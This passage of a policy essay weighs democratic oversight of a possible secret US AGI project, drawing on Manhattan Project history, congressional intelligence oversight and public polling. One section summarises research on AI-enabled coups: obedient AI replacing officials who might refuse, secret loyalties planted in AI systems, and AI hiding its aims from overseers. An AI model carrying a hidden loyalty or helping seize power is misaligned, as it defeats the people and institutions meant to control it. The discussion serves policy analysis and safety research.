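Trump prefers what he calls a "partnership", in which AI companies would give something back to the public, perhaps as dividends. Altman told Sanders that he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies, but couldn't support a 50% stake (Cappelletti and Kim, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, 2026). OpenAI has reportedly proposed 5% of its own shares, worth about $42.6 billion (Techdirt, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism*, 2026). A stake that small would give the public some money but little control,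 and would give the government a financial reason to regulate the company leniently.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes government ownership altogether. He wrote on X in June that nationalisation would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress, according to Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. He warned that a government AI could rewrite history, conduct mass surveillance of Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He doesn't think beating China would count as winning the race if America ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

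Sacks's warning applies better to a closed project than to Sanders's bill. Under the bill, several companies would still sell their models, and customers could notice if a model began to output government propaganda. A closed project could use its AI for surveillance without the public knowing the AI existed.

Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) also objects from the left, arguing that AI's purpose is to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that nationalising it would not change this. Readers who find that too sweeping could still agree that public ownership doesn't guarantee public benefit.

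### When voters can accept a secret

Every democracy keeps some secrets, and some policies would stop working if citizens debated them in full. In *Democratic Secrecy*, Thompson (1999) proposes that officials may keep something secret if the secrecy is necessary and the decision to keep it secret is public. For example, a town can debate and vote on whether its police should use unmarked cars without publishing a list of the cars.

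In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that the right to know and the state's right to keep secrets come from the same principles. People disagree about what information they need, so they have to settle the matter democratically. A freedom of information law both gives citizens access to some documents and establishes what the state may withhold.

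Mokrosinska discusses a case in which Serbia's intelligence agency refused to give a Belgrade campaign group information that the country's information commissioner had ordered it to release. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the refusal violated the group's rights. By the same reasoning, Congress could allow an AGI project to keep secrets, but the project couldn't decide for itself which ones.

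The table applies Thompson's test to the five things that a "share none" policy withholds.

| What the project withholds | Could voters approve this without seeing it? | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | That the model exists and who is responsible for guarding it |
| Methods | Mostly | What rules the AI follows and whose orders it obeys |
| Access to models | Yes, with conditions | Which officials use the AI, and for what |
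| Capability results | Only for a limited time | Roughly what the AI can do |
| Safety findings | Generally not | The findings, apart from flaws that attackers could still exploit |

Voters can decide whether the military should guard a model's weights without seeing them. The same is true of training methods, except that training also shapes whom the AI obeys. Voters who agree to keep an efficient training method secret haven't agreed to an AI that puts the president's orders above the law. They might also accept having no access to the AI themselves, but object if they learned that the president's campaign staff had it.

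Capability results are harder, because voters can't judge whether a secret is worth keeping without some idea of what it is. Suppose Congress voted in 2027 to hide the test results of a very good programming assistant, and a year later the project had a system that could disable another country's nuclear forces. The law would still apply, but voters would never have considered whether to hide a system like that. To pass Thompson's test, Congress could make the law expire every year or require the president to announce when the AI passed certain thresholds, though such announcements could alarm China.

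Secrecy is hardest to justify for safety findings. Voters need them to decide whether the project should continue, and hiding them is rarely necessary to stay ahead of a rival.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that a democracy has to survive before it can hold anyone to account. Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project this way, calling self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance". In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska answers that if a serious enough threat can override accountability, each new threat becomes a reason to lower the standard for what counts as serious. An AGI race would provide many such reasons, since officials could always say that China was a few months from winning.

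The public might not be able to check that claim. The US government justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly with classified information about weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. In *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, Chinen (2009) accepts that disclosure can destroy a source of intelligence, as it would have if the Americans had revealed that they had broken Japan's diplomatic codes before Pearl Harbor. But he advises people to ask tough questions and to heavily discount the case for secrecy if they don't get satisfactory answers.

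Mokrosinska allows that citizens may later be glad that officials kept a secret they had no right to keep. She calls this vindication, a term she takes from David Owen, and distinguishes it from justification. Americans could make that judgement about the Manhattan Project. The government announced the bomb in August 1945 and published a technical history within a week. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. A closed AGI project could be vindicated only if the people who ran it still had to accept the public's judgement afterwards.

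### What Congress knew about the bomb

Congress funded the Manhattan Project for years before most of its members knew what they were paying for. The War Department hid the money in vaguely named parts of the army's budget. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three House leaders about the bomb, and in June he told four senators. Those seven of Congress's 531 members were supposed to represent everyone else's interest in a project that cost about $2 billion. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* points out that officials kept the project from Congress partly because they feared Congress would cut off the money.

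Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on waste in the war effort, came close to discovering the Manhattan Project in 1943. His investigators asked about an enormous plant in Washington state that the project was building to make plutonium. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to drop the inquiry, and he did. Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president and less than four months before the attack on Hiroshima. A president who inherited a secret AGI project could likewise have little time to learn about it and only its own leaders to ask.

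### Oversight of secret programmes today

Congress has much more access now. In the mid-1970s a Senate inquiry exposed illegal domestic spying and plots to assassinate foreign leaders, and each chamber then created a permanent intelligence committee. The law requires the president to keep these committees "fully and currently informed". For the most sensitive covert operations, the president can limit notice to the "Gang of Eight", both parties' leaders in each chamber and on each intelligence committee.

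A military AGI project would more likely be a special access programme, which has stricter controls than ordinary classified work. The secretary of defense must report on these programmes to four congressional committees every year, and must normally give 30 days' notice before starting one. For the most secret programmes, the secretary can leave details out of the reports and give them only to the senior member from each party on each committee, again eight people.

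This kind of oversight can catch waste. In 2004 Democrats on the Senate intelligence committee publicly attacked the cost of a programme they weren't allowed to name. Newspapers identified it as a stealth satellite, and the government reportedly cancelled it in 2007.

The committees can also uncover abuses, though sometimes only after they have ended. For a 2014 report on the CIA's torture of prisoners, Senate staff reviewed more than six million pages of records and found that the agency had repeatedly misled Congress. The programme ran from 2002 to 2009, and the CIA didn't brief the full committee until 2006. During the inquiry, CIA officers improperly searched computers the investigators were using.

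Legislators who are told about a secret programme can't always scrutinise it properly. In 2003 the government told Senator Jay Rockefeller about its warrantless surveillance of Americans' communications, but secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. The public learned of it from the *New York Times* more than two years later.

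In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew this was false but couldn't say so without revealing classified information. Three months later, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the agency did collect such data.

An AGI project would be even harder for a few legislators to oversee. Rockefeller complained that he was no technician, but he knew what the surveillance programme was for. Eight members of Congress would have to judge whether an AI was hiding its aims, which experts with full access may be unable to determine. The members would need their own technical staff, with clearances and access to the models, and a way to warn their colleagues when they disagreed with the project's leaders.

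### How AI could help someone seize power

A leader who wants to ignore courts and legislators still needs many people to cooperate. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders. Within about three hours of the declaration, 190 of the 300 legislators had got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before morning.

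*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader could use systems designed to obey one person in place of people who might refuse an illegal order. Someone could also plant a secret loyalty in systems that appeared to serve the state. A small group with exclusive access to the best AI could get superhuman help with planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

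Replacing people with AI is dangerous because it removes those who might refuse to help with a coup. Suppose a coup needs 50 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing the plot. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI that obeys the plotters replaces 45 of them, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Real officials influence one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, and copies of one AI model would probably all help or all refuse.

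An AI trained to refuse illegal orders might refuse them more reliably than frightened soldiers do, which could benefit the public. But someone has to decide which orders count as illegal, and outsiders have to be able to check that nobody has changed the rules. A government project would have no outside supplier to insist on limits the way Anthropic did with Claude.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, publish the rules it follows, and let independent experts check it for secret loyalties. They say governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to take over. Several institutions should also have access to the most powerful systems, so that courts and legislators don't have much weaker AI than the president. They advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless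 it is needed to reduce other risks, and to make any central project coup-proof from the start.

Congress could require some safeguards inside a closed project. It could give legislators their own copy of the AI and require several officials to approve changes to its training. But publishing the rules would break a "share none" policy, and a project with only one model couldn't offer the military a choice of suppliers.

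Kokotajlo describes how secrecy might protect plotters inside an AGI project. He argues that the project's leaders would want to involve the president early, even if they had bad intentions. If they kept the president out and an employee reported them, the White House might shut the project down, but if the president were already a partner, the employee would look like a traitor. He also expects milder temptations. Leaders who had taken reckless risks might fear prosecution if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid it.

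Supporters of a state project, including Aschenbrenner, reply that a private laboratory could do the same things with fewer checks. Kokotajlo's argument was about companies, so it doesn't favour leaving AGI to them. It is also easier to imagine Congress demanding clearances and access for its staff at a government project than at a company that can sue.

But a chief executive who attempted a coup would begin without an army, and the government could send police to the laboratory. A president who attempted one with a military AGI project would already command the AI, the soldiers guarding it and the federal agents who might otherwise investigate. The president's AI would only have to keep the state's forces obedient, not defeat them as the executive's would. Private control has weaker everyday checks, but it leaves someone outside the project able to intervene. That advantage would disappear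 if a company's AI could defeat the state, or if the company's chief executive and the president worked together.

### Presidential control of AGI

Gibbons compares the president's nuclear authority with the power of AI company executives, but a closed military project would give the president both. The president alone can order a nuclear strike. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, according to polling that Gibbons cites, and some members of Congress have proposed laws requiring more than one person to approve the first use of nuclear weapons. Some other nuclear powers already require more than one person's approval.

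The main excuse for giving a president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is that there might be only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. Training an AGI takes months, so a president would have time to consult Congress before starting a dangerous training run or giving the AI control of weapons. There is therefore much less reason to leave those decisions to one person.

Nuclear weapons still need people to launch them. James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, later said that in Nixon's last days in office he had told commanders to check any unusual orders from the White House with him. It isn't clear that he had the right to do this, but he could do it because Nixon's orders had to pass through people. If AGI ran the chain of command, an official in Schlesinger's position might have no human commanders to instruct.

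### What the public thinks

Americans don't seem to trust companies or the government with advanced AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. More people feared that the government would regulate AI too little (58%) than too much (21%).

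These answers are evidence of support for stronger AI regulation, but not for a national project, because Pew didn't ask about building AI in secret. People who distrust the government as a regulator might distrust it even more as a developer, or they might think soldiers would do a better job than civilian officials.

A Future of Life Institute survey from October 2025 found that 64% of American adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its choice of questions may have affected the result. But if the result is roughly right, a government that wanted to race could expect strong opposition to any request for permission, which would give it another reason to keep the project secret.

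### Countries without a vote

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and have no vote there, so American elections can't give a president their consent. Yet they could die too if an American project lost control of its AGI, and if the project succeeded, they might have to live under terms set in Washington.

Nuclear testing is a milder example of the same problem. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. The bomb's designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but they had misunderstood one of the nuclear reactions, and it was equal to 15 million. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. Neither the islanders nor the crew had any say in the test or any chance to question the secret calculations.

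The wartime atomic pact that Aschenbrenner wants to copy suggests that even allies could lose a say promised to them in secret. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States promised not to use the bomb against anyone without Britain's consent, which Britain gave in July 1945. Most of Congress didn't know about the agreement when it passed a law in 1946 that ended most atomic cooperation with Britain. The senator who sponsored the law later said he would have acted differently if he had known about the pact.

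Washington's June export order against Anthropic cut off U.S. allies too, and their citizens had no vote on it. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China.

Supporters of an American project can fairly reply that Chinese control would be worse, since even China's own citizens can't vote out their government. If one of the two is certain to dominate, many countries would probably prefer the United States. But that preference wouldn't entitle America to take avoidable risks with other people's lives, or to hide those risks. A foreign government that learned of a dangerous flaw could prepare for an accident, check its own systems or press Washington to stop, all without a copy of the weights.
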